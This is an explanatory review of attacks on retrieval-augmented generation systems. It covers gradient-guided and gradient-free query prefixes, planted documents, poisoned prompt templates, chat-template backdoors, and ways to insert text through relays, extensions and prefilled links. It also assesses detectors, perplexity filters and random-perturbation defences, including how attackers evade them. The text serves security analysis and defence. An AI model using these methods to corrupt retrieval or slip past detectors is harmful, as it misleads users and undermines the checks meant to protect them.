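Readable text has a clearer advantage with retrievers, as one comparison in *Someone Hid It!* shows by accident. The researchers gave a language model the user's question and asked it for words that would hide a document. The words it wrote made the document easier to find on all seven retrievers. On Qwen1.5-7B, for example, recall rose from 44.2% to 49.4%. The model had apparently written about the subject despite the instruction, and every retriever responded to the extra relevant words.

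This suggests that the two kinds of GGPP prefix in the paper's appendix would transfer very differently. Putting Ernst Otto Fischer's full name in front of a question would probably move it closer to the passage about him in most retrievers. A string of fragments that depends on the peculiarities of GPT-J-6B has no similar reason to work on other models.

Confundo's passages also state the false answer, so their success on unfamiliar generators doesn't show that a prefix could override a correct passage there.

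### Searching on the target system

An attacker who can get scores from the target system doesn't need a prefix made on another model, and may not need gradients either. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B with random candidate tokens instead of ones suggested by the gradient. In two of the four task settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. Both versions used the model's loss to choose among the candidates, so the attacker still needed a way to measure progress.

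DeRAG, the gradient-free search by Wang and Yu, applies this idea to retrieval. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidate suffixes and combines them to make new ones. For each position, it takes the embeddings of tokens from three candidates and computes:

m = a + F · (b − c)

F controls the size of the change. If each embedding were a single number, with a = 2, b = 5, c = 3 and F = 0.5, then m would be 3, and the search would pick the token whose embedding is closest to 3. The search then mixes the new tokens with those of an existing candidate and keeps the result if it brings the target passage at least as close to the top k as that candidate did. One version starts with a single token and adds more, up to five, only when it stops making progress.

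Wang and Yu tested this version on BERT embeddings and on BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 doesn't use embeddings, so GGPP can't attack it. The table shows how often the target passage reached first place and the top ten in stores of 1,000 documents.

| Dataset | BERT: first | BERT: top ten | BM25: first | BM25: top ten |
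|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 19.8% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 89.0% |
| FiQA | 12.6% | 52.0% | 27.0% | 81.0% |
| FEVER | 18.5% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 96.0% |
| MS MARCO | 57.0% | 100.0% | 71.0% | 99.0% |

On BERT, these rates are close to GGPP's on the first three datasets, though GGPP moved the target passage to first place more often on MS MARCO. DeRAG's suffixes were shorter, averaging 1.3 to 2.8 tokens on BERT compared with GGPP's five. BM25 was easier to manipulate, probably because one rare word from the target passage can raise that passage's score considerably.

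DeRAG builds a new suffix for each question and each retriever, so none of these figures measures transfer. On BERT, a search averaged about 500 to 3,400 steps per question, depending on the dataset.

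## Who could put a prefix into someone else's question?

People who ask a RAG system a question usually want the right answer, so they have no reason to add a prefix that spoils it. The attack is a threat only if someone else can insert text into their question. There are several ways to do this, but most suit GGPP poorly because it needs the exact question, the retriever's weights, and both the original and the target passage.

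| Channel | What the outsider knows about the question | Can the added text affect retrieval? | Use of a prefix made for one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay between the user and the RAG system | Exact wording, once it arrives | Yes | Only if someone asks that question |
| Relay between the RAG system and its language model | Exact wording and the retrieved passages | Usually not | None for retrieval |
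| Shared instruction template | At most the likely subject | Yes, if the system embeds the instructions with the question | Very little |
| Browser extension | Exact wording, as the user types it | Yes | Only if someone asks that question |
| Link that fills in a prompt | Everything, because the outsider writes it | Yes | The prefix fits the question |

### Software that relays the question

Many people reach language models through relays, services that pass requests on to a model provider. Relays may be cheaper than the official service or available in more countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial relays that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a relay can read or change an encrypted request because it decrypts the request before sending it on over a second encrypted connection.

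A relay between a RAG system and its language model receives the question after retrieval, so adding a GGPP prefix there would be too late to affect which passages are retrieved. But it also receives those passages and could edit them directly, for instance by replacing "magnetic resonance" with "sandwich compounds" in the passage on Ernst.

An attacker who controls a relay between the user and the RAG system can influence retrieval, but sees each question only when the user sends it. The attacker would have to delay the question while searching for a prefix, or prepare prefixes in advance and wait for someone to ask one of the expected questions in the expected words.

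Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 answers to coding and software-setup requests for harmful packages, commands and web addresses, but confirmed no cases of injected content. This test couldn't show what, if anything, the relays had added to the requests. For one request, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported between 4,416 and 4,418, of which 4,224 came from a cache. The relays may have added a hidden prompt or just changed the accounting. Because a cache stores text for reuse, any hidden text was probably the same for many requests rather than a prefix made for one question.

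Liu and colleagues did find tampering in another study. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), 9 of the study's 428 relays inserted malicious tool calls, which are instructions for an agent to run a program. Those relays altered the model's output, not the user's question.

### Plain text added on the way

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, measured how well an intermediary could cause factual errors with ordinary text. They tested three additions:

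- an instruction after the question to give a wrong answer
- a false statement before the question, such as one that credits another scientist with the prize in question
- a statement before the question about an unrelated subject

They drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and tested each model only on the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. The table shows how often the models then answered incorrectly, averaged over the datasets.

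| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.5% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36.4% | 43.8% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.7% | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.3% | 69.6% | 30.3% |
| Average | 55.3% | 42.9% | 26.3% |

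The simplest attack was the most successful on average. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly because it is good at following instructions. But telling a model to answer wrongly doesn't determine which wrong answer it gives. The false statement contains a specific wrong answer, but the researchers counted any wrong answer as a success, so the rate for that answer could be lower than 42.9%.

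The unrelated statement is a rough control for the effect of adding any text. On GPT-4o, the false statement caused no more errors than the unrelated one, and on Llama-3-8B it caused fewer. On the other five models, the content of the false statement clearly mattered.

The models answered without retrieved passages, and none of the attacks used gradients, so the experiment provides no evidence that GGPP works. It does show what an intermediary can achieve without searching for an optimized prefix, and a gradient-guided prefix would have to do better to be worth the effort.

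### The same text for every question

Wang and colleagues tested PIDP-Attack, which combines added text with planted passages and does not require the attacker to know the user's question in advance. They assume that the attacker controls something like a compromised plug-in or proxy, which adds the same instruction and the attacker's own question to whatever the user asks. Each of the five planted passages begins with the attacker's question, followed by about 100 words supporting a false answer, so the added text also makes the retriever more likely to select these passages.

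The method's pseudocode includes a step to optimise the added text, but the experiments used a fixed template. The 98.1% success rate is an average over eight models and three datasets, with Contriever as the retriever and five passages in the prompt. The attacker used one question per dataset, so this average covers only three false answers. The average also leaves out other tested models, including some on which PIDP-Attack did worse than PoisonedRAG.

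On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two planted passages were enough for a success rate above 95% with Llama and Qwen models. On MS MARCO, the rate was about 30% with one passage and over 90% with five.

The 45.8% average for the added text without planted passages is easy to misread. It comes from a looser measure that also counts replies containing any significant word from the attacker's question, so a reply that only mentions *Inception* would count. Under the strict measure, the rate was often close to zero, as expected, because the added text asks the attacker's question without stating the false answer, and the model has no information about which wrong director the attacker chose.

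GGPP's 82.9% success rate comes from an experiment that used planted passages, written for each question. PoisonedRAG, which plants passages but leaves the question unchanged, averaged 92%. On MS MARCO, 88% of the passages retrieved under PoisonedRAG were planted, compared with 60% under GGPP. Unless the planted passages differed in quality, the GGPP prefix seems to have made the attack less effective. The 82.9% is therefore almost no evidence of how often a prefix causes false answers when the store contains no planted passages.

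### Templates that people share

People often copy ready-made instructions from sites such as GitHub and Reddit and add them to their own questions. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, describe an attack that exploits this habit. The attacker publishes a useful-looking template, such as one asking for affordable medicines, and adds five documents to the system's document store that share unusual phrases with the template. When someone uses the template to ask about a subject the attacker has chosen, such as parasites, the system is meant to retrieve the planted documents and recommend the attacker's product. Questions on other subjects are meant to get normal answers.

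The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the wording of the template and the documents and keeps the versions with the best scores. The score is:

λ₁ · s(planted, chosen) − λ₂ · s(genuine, chosen) + λ₃ · s(genuine, other)

Here, s is the average cosine similarity between a set of documents and a set of questions with the template attached. The first two terms reward wording that brings questions on the chosen subject closer to the planted documents and farther from genuine ones. The third rewards wording that keeps other questions close to genuine documents, so that the template remains useful. The λs are weights.

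| Document store | Success before optimisation | Success after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| MedSquad (medicine) | 71.42% | 95.23% |
| AmazonQA (products) | 41.20% | 91.66% |
| MoviesQA (films) | 71.40% | 93.64% |

The optimisation added 22 to 50 percentage points, but the unoptimised template and documents already worked in most cases on two of the three stores. The samples may have been small, since many of the paper's percentages are multiples of 1/21.

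The attack doesn't depend much on the template's exact wording: it still succeeded 76% of the time on MedSquad after five words were randomly changed. The search used many phrasings of each question, whereas GGPP fits its prefix to one. Someone who publishes a template doesn't know what people will ask with it, so a prefix made for a question about Ernst would be of little use in a template.

AIP uses no gradients, but it needs an embedding model to score the candidates. All the attacks also relied on planted documents, so the results don't show what an altered template could do without them.

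A chat template is a small program that comes with a downloadable model and puts each conversation into the format the model requires. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered such templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The attacker only has to republish a popular model with the altered template and wait for people to download it. Across 18 models, the instruction reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. Without the trigger phrase, the models performed as usual.

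A chat template can contain conditions, so it could in principle hold a separate prefix for each expected question. But the template normally runs after retrieval, when the generator receives its prompt, so those prefixes couldn't change which passages the system finds. Fogel and colleagues didn't need optimised tokens because the models followed the hidden instruction.

### Browser extensions and links

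A browser extension can change a question before it leaves the user's computer. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how an extension without special permissions wrote its own prompts to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and read the replies. LayerX, which sells protection against such extensions, demonstrated data theft and didn't try to cause false answers, but its work shows that an extension can read and alter the prompt. An attacker using an extension would face the same difficulty as one using a relay, because the question isn't available until the user types it.

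GGPP is better suited to links that open a chat with a prompt already filled in, which many AI assistants accept. Whoever creates the link chooses every word, so an attacker can compute a prefix for that exact question in advance. The attacker would still need the retriever's weights and some knowledge of the document store, and the user might notice the odd text in the input field.

Companies already use such links to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Websites put the links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts typically asked the assistant to summarise a page and to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it would favour the company in later conversations. Free tools generate these buttons, which helps explain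 why they have spread.

All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but gives no success rate.

The prompts Microsoft published are in plain English and contain no optimised tokens. All 50 included a command such as "remember". The search queries that Microsoft recommends to other organisations look for words of this kind, so they would miss a prefix made of fragments. The cases therefore show that plain text is in use, but optimised text may be in use as well.

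### Would a real attacker use gradients?

Security researchers have argued for years about how realistic such attacks are, mostly over other kinds of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the sceptical view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had done so in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, because outsiders don't have the models' weights and usually can't query them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that many wouldn't achieve the attacker's goal, or that ordinary security measures would largely deal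 with them.

The objection is especially strong for prefixes because anyone who can alter the question can add a false claim or an instruction to answer wrongly. This requires no access to the model's weights and no search, and it works on models from different companies, whereas gradient prefixes have shown little sign of transferring between unrelated models. An attacker who also controls the reply can write the false answer directly.

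Fastowski and colleagues give two reasons to alter the question rather than the answer. Some systems attach a cryptographic signature to the model's reply, so a recipient who checks it would notice if the answer had been rewritten. A reply to an altered question would still carry a valid signature. The false answer is also in the model's usual style, which makes users less suspicious. These are good reasons to tamper with questions, but they apply equally to adding a plain false statement to the question, so they don't explain why an attacker would need gradients.

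One reason to take gradient attacks seriously is that many embedding models are free to download, so an attacker who finds out which one a system uses can get its weights without breaking in. This makes the worst case that Vassilev and colleagues want defenders to test more likely than it sounds. Attackers also may not need the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could run a search like GCG by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. Hofer and colleagues had some success this way, though they still needed the model's loss.

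For now, the sceptics have the better argument about real attacks on RAG systems. An attacker might prefer a gradient prefix if filters blocked plain instructions but let meaningless fragments through, and if the attacker knew both the retriever and the question, but no documented case meets these conditions.

GGPP is more useful as a stress test, because a system's developers have everything it requires, including the complete document store and a record of real questions. They can measure how often five added tokens push the right passage out of the results, and compare retrievers on the same questions before choosing one. Testing random tokens and the target's name as well would show how much of the effect comes from the search. A working prefix shows that the retriever has a weakness, though an outsider may have no way to exploit it. A failed search doesn't rule out a weakness, because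 a longer search might succeed.

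## Can such prefixes be detected or blocked?

Hu and colleagues built two detectors for GGPP prefixes, and both did well in their tests. Each uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. But the tests were small, and every control question also had a prefix, while most real questions have none. The detectors may therefore not do as well in a working system.

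### What a prefix changes inside the model

A transformer updates the vector for each token layer by layer:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l. The attention output aₗ brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge in the MLP blocks.

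Causal tracing, which Hu and colleagues used on GPT-J-6B, estimates which of these states matter for an answer:

1. Run the model on the question and save its internal states.
2. Run it again with some states corrupted, so that the correct answer becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, restoring one saved state at a time, and measure how much the correct answer recovers.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 in the first run and 0.10 in the second. A state that raises it to 0.40 when restored carries much of the information the model needs, while one that raises it only to 0.11 carries little.

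As noted earlier, a GGPP prefix removed the signal at the laureate's name. It also shifted the pattern in the full hidden states, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the model's activations could reveal a prefix.

The traces don't include a harmless prefix for comparison, so some of the change in activations may come from adding any text. A detector has to distinguish an attack from ordinary variation in how people write, which is harder than showing that an attack changes the activations.

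### Two probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The first of the two, SATe, adapts an earlier method, the SAT probe, which treats a factual question as a set of constraints. In the Ernst example, the answer has to fit the name, the birth date and the prize. The SAT probe predicts factual errors from how much the model attends to the tokens that state these constraints. SATe instead uses attention weights to detect changes in the question's embedding.

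SATe takes every attention weight in the model as input. GPT-J-6B has 448 attention heads, each with a weight for every pair of tokens. Hu and colleagues padded the questions to 100 tokens, and the input sizes they report imply another five for the prefix, which gives 448 × 105² = 4,939,200 inputs.

The second probe, ACT, reads only the last layer. With 4,096 activations at each of 105 positions, it has 430,080 inputs. It combines them by logistic regression:

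p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Here p is the estimated probability of an attack, each x is an activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

For each of the four document stores, the researchers took 100 questions with GGPP prefixes from their earlier experiment. They also gave the same questions control prefixes of equal length, made from important words in the original passage so that the system would still retrieve it. They trained on 60% of these 200 examples, tested on the other 40%, and averaged the results over ten runs.

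The table shows the range of AUROC across the four stores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen control question, so guessing gives 50%.

| Embedding model | SATe: AUROC | ACT: AUROC | SATe: response time | ACT: response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 98.6–99.9% | 87.9–98.3% | 19.0 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 96.6–98.1% | 96.2–99.6% | 58.5 ms | 2.4 ms |
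| Qwen-7B | 91.3–98.7% | 86.4–94.3% | 61.1 ms | 2.4 ms |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 99.9–100% | 99.9–100% | 71.1 ms | 3.2 ms |

ACT was about 20 to 25 times as fast as SATe and did better on three of the four stores with Mistral-7B. The measured times can't include running the language model, which takes far longer on the ordinary processor used for the test. But a system that embeds questions with such a model runs it anyway, so ACT would add almost no delay.

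Hu and colleagues also tested detection on the celebrity questions, where prefixes changed answers without any retrieval. On GPT-J-6B, ACT had an AUROC of 94.5% and the original SAT probe had one of 95.7%. Each caught 91.4% of the manipulations, and results on Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were similar. The paper doesn't describe the control prompts for this test, so it is hard to tell what the probes were distinguishing.

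### What ACT may have learned

ACT has about 430,000 weights and 120 training examples. With so many more weights than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. A probe that had only memorised its training examples would do no better than chance on the held-out questions. To do better, ACT must have found a pattern that both sets share.

A probe could separate GGPP prefixes from control prefixes by detecting a change of topic, which isn't necessarily a sign of an attack. The control prefixes came from the original passage, so they matched the question's subject, while the GGPP prefixes pulled the question toward another passage. In the Ernst example, a control prefix might contain "spectroscopy", whereas the GGPP prefix names Fischer. Such a probe might raise a false alarm when a user mentions one chemist before asking about another. Some GGPP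 prefixes also contain odd fragments, which a probe could recognise without any information about retrieval.

Each question appears with both kinds of prefix, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising certain questions. But the test apparently included no questions without a prefix, which are most of what a real system receives. ACT also has separate weights for each position, so removing a prefix could change the weights applied to every word of the question, depending on where the padding goes.

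Better controls would include ordinary questions, greetings, unrelated opening sentences and random fragments that leave retrieval unchanged. Training a probe on three of the stores and testing it on the fourth would show whether it works on new subjects. In their survey, Xu and colleagues class the detector as a secondary contribution of an attack paper, which may explain why its evaluation was limited.

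### Most alarms would be false

Half the questions in the ACT test were attacks, but in a real system attacks would be rare. On IMDB with Mistral-7B, ACT had a recall of 96.2%, meaning that it caught that share of attacks, and a precision of 97.6%, meaning that this share of its alarms were real. Together these figures imply a false alarm on about 2.4% of control questions:

0.962 × (1 − 0.976) / 0.976 ≈ 0.024

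The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 questions with different numbers of attacks.

| Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48,100 | 1,183 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 2,342 | 29% |
| 100 | 96 | 2,363 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 2,365 | 0.4% |

If one question in 1,000 is an attack, only about 4% of alarms are real. One of ACT's weaker results was on the book store with Qwen-7B, where precision was 81.8% and recall 78.6%. At the same attack rate, fewer than 0.5% of those alarms would be real.

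If one question in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. The experiment was too small to measure a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms on 100 control questions could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The perfect precision on SFR-Embedding-Mistral therefore doesn't show that ACT would be usable with that model.

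The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Refusing to answer 2.4% of legitimate questions would annoy users, but running a second search for those questions would take little extra computation.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes that detect harmful requests can do very badly outside their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but they recognised only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on examples from its training datasets but recognised only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench.

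A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, so the probes may have relied on wording rather than on whether a request was harmful. To check, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each request, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%.

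ACT could have the same weakness, since Hu and colleagues trained and tested it on questions with similar wording. One easy check would be to run a word-count classifier on the same prefixes. If it did nearly as well as ACT, the activations would add little.

Newer probes do better on unfamiliar data but still miss many attacks. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of attacks and ordinary chats, testing each probe on a dataset left out of its training. After the user's text, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify it, read the activations at that point, then removed the instruction before the model answered. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC from 80% to 90% on one difficult dataset and from 81% to 91% on another. The average gain was about 4 percentage points on Llama, 3 on Gemma and less than 1 on Qwen.

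Asking the model to sort the text into meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking whether it was malicious. Naming the real classes helped mainly when the detector had to keep false alarms very low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, David and Fomin describe their recall as in the range of the 43% reported by an earlier study. With that recall and one attack in 1,000 questions, about 4% of alarms would again be real attacks. These tests covered jailbreaks and planted instructions but not GGPP prefixes.

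### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is low for common phrases and high for strings of fragments. The filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

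A filter that checks the perplexity of a whole text can miss a short prefix. Suppose a question has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. Adding five tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each raises the perplexity of the whole text to about 40, which might still pass, even though the perplexity of those five tokens alone is 10,000. Filters can therefore compute perplexity over a short window that moves along the text.

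Even a windowed filter has limits. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), such filters are likely to catch only unreadable text and may raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) notes that attackers have beaten perplexity filters by repeating the prompt or the added text. A filter might catch GGPP prefixes made of fragments but would probably pass one that contains only Fischer's name.

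An attacker can also look for optimised text that stays below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that the planted documents they optimised in the Joint-GCG experiments had visibly higher perplexity than genuine ones. They then ran a search that rejected any candidate with perplexity above the normal range. Qwen2 still gave the chosen false answer 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for the same documents without optimisation. The unrestricted search had reached 96%, but with 64 rounds instead of 32, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

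Defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 such defences. Hu and colleagues tested ACT only on prefixes from a search that did not account for the detector.

### Random changes to the text

SmoothLLM defends against optimised text by randomly replacing some characters in a prompt, on the theory that a few typos will disrupt a carefully chosen string of tokens but leave a person's request understandable. In its original form, it does this to several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the results.

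Wang and colleagues applied it to Joint-GCG on MS MARCO, changing 5% of the characters. The table shows how often the model gave the chosen false answer and how often it answered correctly without an attack.

| Retriever and generator | False answers: no defence | False answers: SmoothLLM | Correct answers: no defence | Correct answers: SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 | 94% | 53% | 77% | 72% |
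| Contriever, Qwen2 | 96% | 56% | 71% | 66% |
| BGE, Llama 3 | 87% | 47% | 87% | 85% |
| BGE, Qwen2 | 92% | 41% | 85% | 82% |

Wang and colleagues describe the attack as "alarmingly potent" even against SmoothLLM. But with Contriever, the unoptimised documents had already succeeded about half the time without the defence, so SmoothLLM seems to have removed nearly all the success that optimisation added. With BGE, the defended attack still succeeded 14 to 16 percentage points more often than the printed controls, but barely more often than the controls implied by the paper's other figures. The remaining success seems to have come mostly from the documents' readable false claims, which a few typos don't remove. Testing the unoptimised documents with SmoothLLM would have shown how much.

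Randomly changing characters in the input is a promising defense against prefixes, because a clean document store contains no planted false answer for the model to retrieve once the prefix fails. If a prefix has 30 characters and each has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is about 79%. A single change can split a token into different tokens and stop the optimized prefix from working.

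Protecting retrieval, though, would require altering the question before embedding it, which could also change the name "Ernst" or the birth date. A prefix containing Fischer's name would probably survive a typo as well as the question does. The Joint-GCG test altered the generator's input, so it doesn't show how often either problem would occur.

### Filters that judge documents

Most defences for RAG inspect the retrieved passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists unusual attention patterns, keywords that appear too often and contradictions between passages as warning signs that such filters use. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) suggests filtering without labelled examples of attacks, by combining the generator's activations, the embeddings of its output and its uncertainty.

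These filters have mixed results even on planted documents. In *SilentRetrieval*, detectors caught 67% to 94% of documents from an older attack but only 9% to 34% of more fluent ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested how well perplexity separates planted passages from genuine ones, and the AUROC was 0.76 on HotpotQA, 0.55 on Natural Questions and 0.20 on the financial dataset FiQA. On FiQA the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would mostly remove genuine ones.

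Even a perfect detector of malicious documents wouldn't stop GGPP, because the passage on Fischer isn't malicious. It is accurate and fluent, and it is the right result for a question about Fischer. Whoever built the store wrote it, and it was there before the attack.

The system could still catch the problem by checking whether the passage is about the person named in the question, or by running a keyword search alongside the embedding search. The keyword search would still match Richard R. Ernst's full name and birth date to his own passage. Prefix fragments that appear in no document would not affect keyword scores, but a prefix containing Fischer's name would raise the score of Fischer's passage. An attacker who knew about the keyword search could target it too, since keyword rankings are also easy to manipulate.

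### Detectors tested on altered questions

Wang and Yu used an existing detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, to check 300 clean questions and 483 with suffixes from their gradient-free search. With the threshold set for at most 1% false alarms, it caught none of the altered questions. At 2%, it caught three and wrongly flagged six clean ones.

The detector's AUROC was 0.20, well below the 0.50 that guessing would give, because it gave the clean question the higher attack score in about 80% of pairs. Wang and Yu take this as evidence that the altered questions are nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, but reversing the scores would produce an AUROC of 0.80, so the two groups did differ in some way. The detector was useless as supplied, but another trained on short additions to questions might do much better.

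Fastowski and colleagues examined the answer rather than the question. They measured a model's uncertainty by the spread of probability over the ten most likely tokens at each step, the answer's perplexity, and the average probability of its tokens. For each model, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to distinguish answers to altered questions from answers to unaltered ones.

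| Text added to the question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 94.8% |
| False statement | 86.7% |
| Unrelated statement | 89.0% |

These results come from detectors that were each trained on one kind of attack. A general detector for all three performed worse, and the operators of a real system wouldn't know in advance which kind to expect.

An attack can make a model more certain of its answers. False statements misled Phi-3.5-mini more often than any other model tested, yet on HotpotQA they lowered the average perplexity of its answers from 1.21 to 1.14. GGPP might have a similar effect if the generator confidently repeats what the wrong passage states. Fastowski and colleagues, who tested models without retrieval, warn that attackers could learn to avoid raising uncertainty.

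A third approach is to find where optimised text begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests such a detector on readable suffixes attached to harmful requests. A prefix may be harder to detect this way because no ordinary text comes before it for comparison.

### Searching again without the opening words

Removing the prefix before retrieval would stop the attack, if the system could tell where the prefix ends. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* describes a system that strips suspicious text from the end of a prompt before the model reads it, and an earlier method, erase-and-check, that deletes parts of a prompt and tests whether the rest is harmful. Neither method transfers directly to RAG, because the user's question is harmless with or without the prefix. The system can compare search results instead.

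*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) uses a comparison like this to look for tampered retrievers. It inserts eight neutral words, such as "please" and "briefly", one at a time and measures how much the set of retrieved passages changes:

distance = 1 − |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

S is the original set and S′ is the new one. The score is the average over the eight versions. Unusually stable and unusually unstable results can both be suspicious. A GGPP search can stop as soon as the target enters the top k, so a small change to the text might push the target out again.

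For a prefix, the natural version of this test is to delete the first few words of the question. In the earlier two-number example, the question with the strong prefix retrieves the passages on Fischer and the third laureate. Without the prefix, it retrieves those on Ernst and Fischer. The two sets share one of three distinct passages, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. With the weak prefix, the question retrieves the same two passages as it does without a prefix, but in a different order, so the distance is 0. The system should therefore compare rankings as well as sets.

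Since the prefix's length is unknown, the system would have to try several cuts, each requiring another embedding and search. Ordinary questions would also trigger the test. For example, deleting "Ernst Otto Fischer" from the start of a question about him would change the results even without an attack. When the results change, the system could give the generator the passages from both searches instead of refusing to answer. That would restore the passage on Ernst after an attack and add only a few unnecessary passages after a false alarm. There appear to be no published results for this defence against GGPP. *SilentRetrieval* lists a related defence, comparing answers to several versions of a question, as untested.

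Having a language model rewrite the question could also remove meaningless fragments, but the model might keep Fischer's name as an intended part of the question. Rewriting can also noticeably worsen retrieval, even if it only replaces one word with a synonym. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant text takes less work, but an attacker who knows its wording can include it in the search for a prefix.

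If the user's software signed each question, as some systems already sign replies, the RAG system could detect any change that a relay made afterwards, without judging whether the text looks suspicious. A signature wouldn't help against a malicious link or browser extension, because those add the prefix before the software signs the question.

### Choosing another retriever

Retrievers differ greatly in how well they resist planted documents. The GGPP results suggest that accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to choosing one that blocks prefixes. The table shows the range over the four stores for each embedding model.

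| Embedding model | Correct passage in top ten, no attack | Target ranks first, with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 51.5–81.7% | 31.3–68.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.6–93.8% | 11.3–38.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 72.2–80.4% | 25.3–29.8% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 96.9–100% | 18.7–71.6% |

SFR-Embedding-Mistral was by far the most accurate model without an attack. The prefixes used against it had ten tokens instead of five, so its attack rates aren't directly comparable with the other models'. Still, on the Nobel store it retrieved the right passage for every unaltered question, and GGPP put the wrong passage first 71.6% of the time.
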